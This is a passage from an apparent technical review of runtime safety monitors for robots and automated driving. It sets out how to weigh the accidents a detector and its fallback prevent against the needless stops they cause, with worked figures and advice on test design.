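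A false alarm does little harm in such a system because the robot only loses some agility. But a robot using the fallback cannot see a gap to prepare to jump it, so Wang and colleagues left gaps and other parkour obstacles out of the comparison.

### Harm avoided and the cost of stopping

To determine whether a detector makes a system safer, evaluators would need to measure the harm that the detector and its fallback prevent together and weigh it against the downsides of their interventions. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) offers three quantities for this: safety gain (the harm the monitor removes), residual hazard (the harm that remains), and availability cost (the useful work lost). *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies them to a monitor for a car's perception system.

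Monitors can make a system much less available and still miss many sources of error. In the vision-based aircraft landing tests in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, all the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3.

To decide whether such a trade is worthwhile, an operator has to put harm and lost work on the same scale:

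$$\text{net benefit} = C_{\text{accident}}\,(A_0 - A_1) - C_{\text{stop}}\,N$$

A₀ is the number of accidents with the policy alone, and A₁ is the number with the detector and fallback, including any accidents the fallback causes. N is the number of needless stops, and the two C terms are the costs of an accident and a stop.

In the arm experiment, PEDM with the freeze fallback would have reduced dangerous drops from 198 to 76 but caused 227 needless stops. It would therefore be worth using if a drop is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a needless stop. If normal episodes outnumbered changed ones by 1,000 to 1, and PEDM stopped 5% of the normal ones, it would cause about 25,000 needless stops while preventing the same 122 drops. A drop would then have to be more than about 200 times as bad as a needless stop for PEDM to be worth using.

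A convincing test would run the same situations with the policy alone, with the detector and fallback, and with the same fallback triggered equally often at random. The random version would show how much of the benefit comes from the detector and how much from stopping often. The detector needs to be compared with both the random version and the policy alone, because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even a deliberately reversed monitor, which raised alarms when the robot was making progress, could beat random alarms and still do worse than never intervening.

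The test would also need normal and dangerous runs in realistic proportions. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, observing 100 dangerous runs takes about a million runs. Developers would therefore have to stage most of the dangerous situations and weight the results by how often each occurs in use. They can estimate those weights from operating records for known hazards, but have no such records for hazards that have never occurred.
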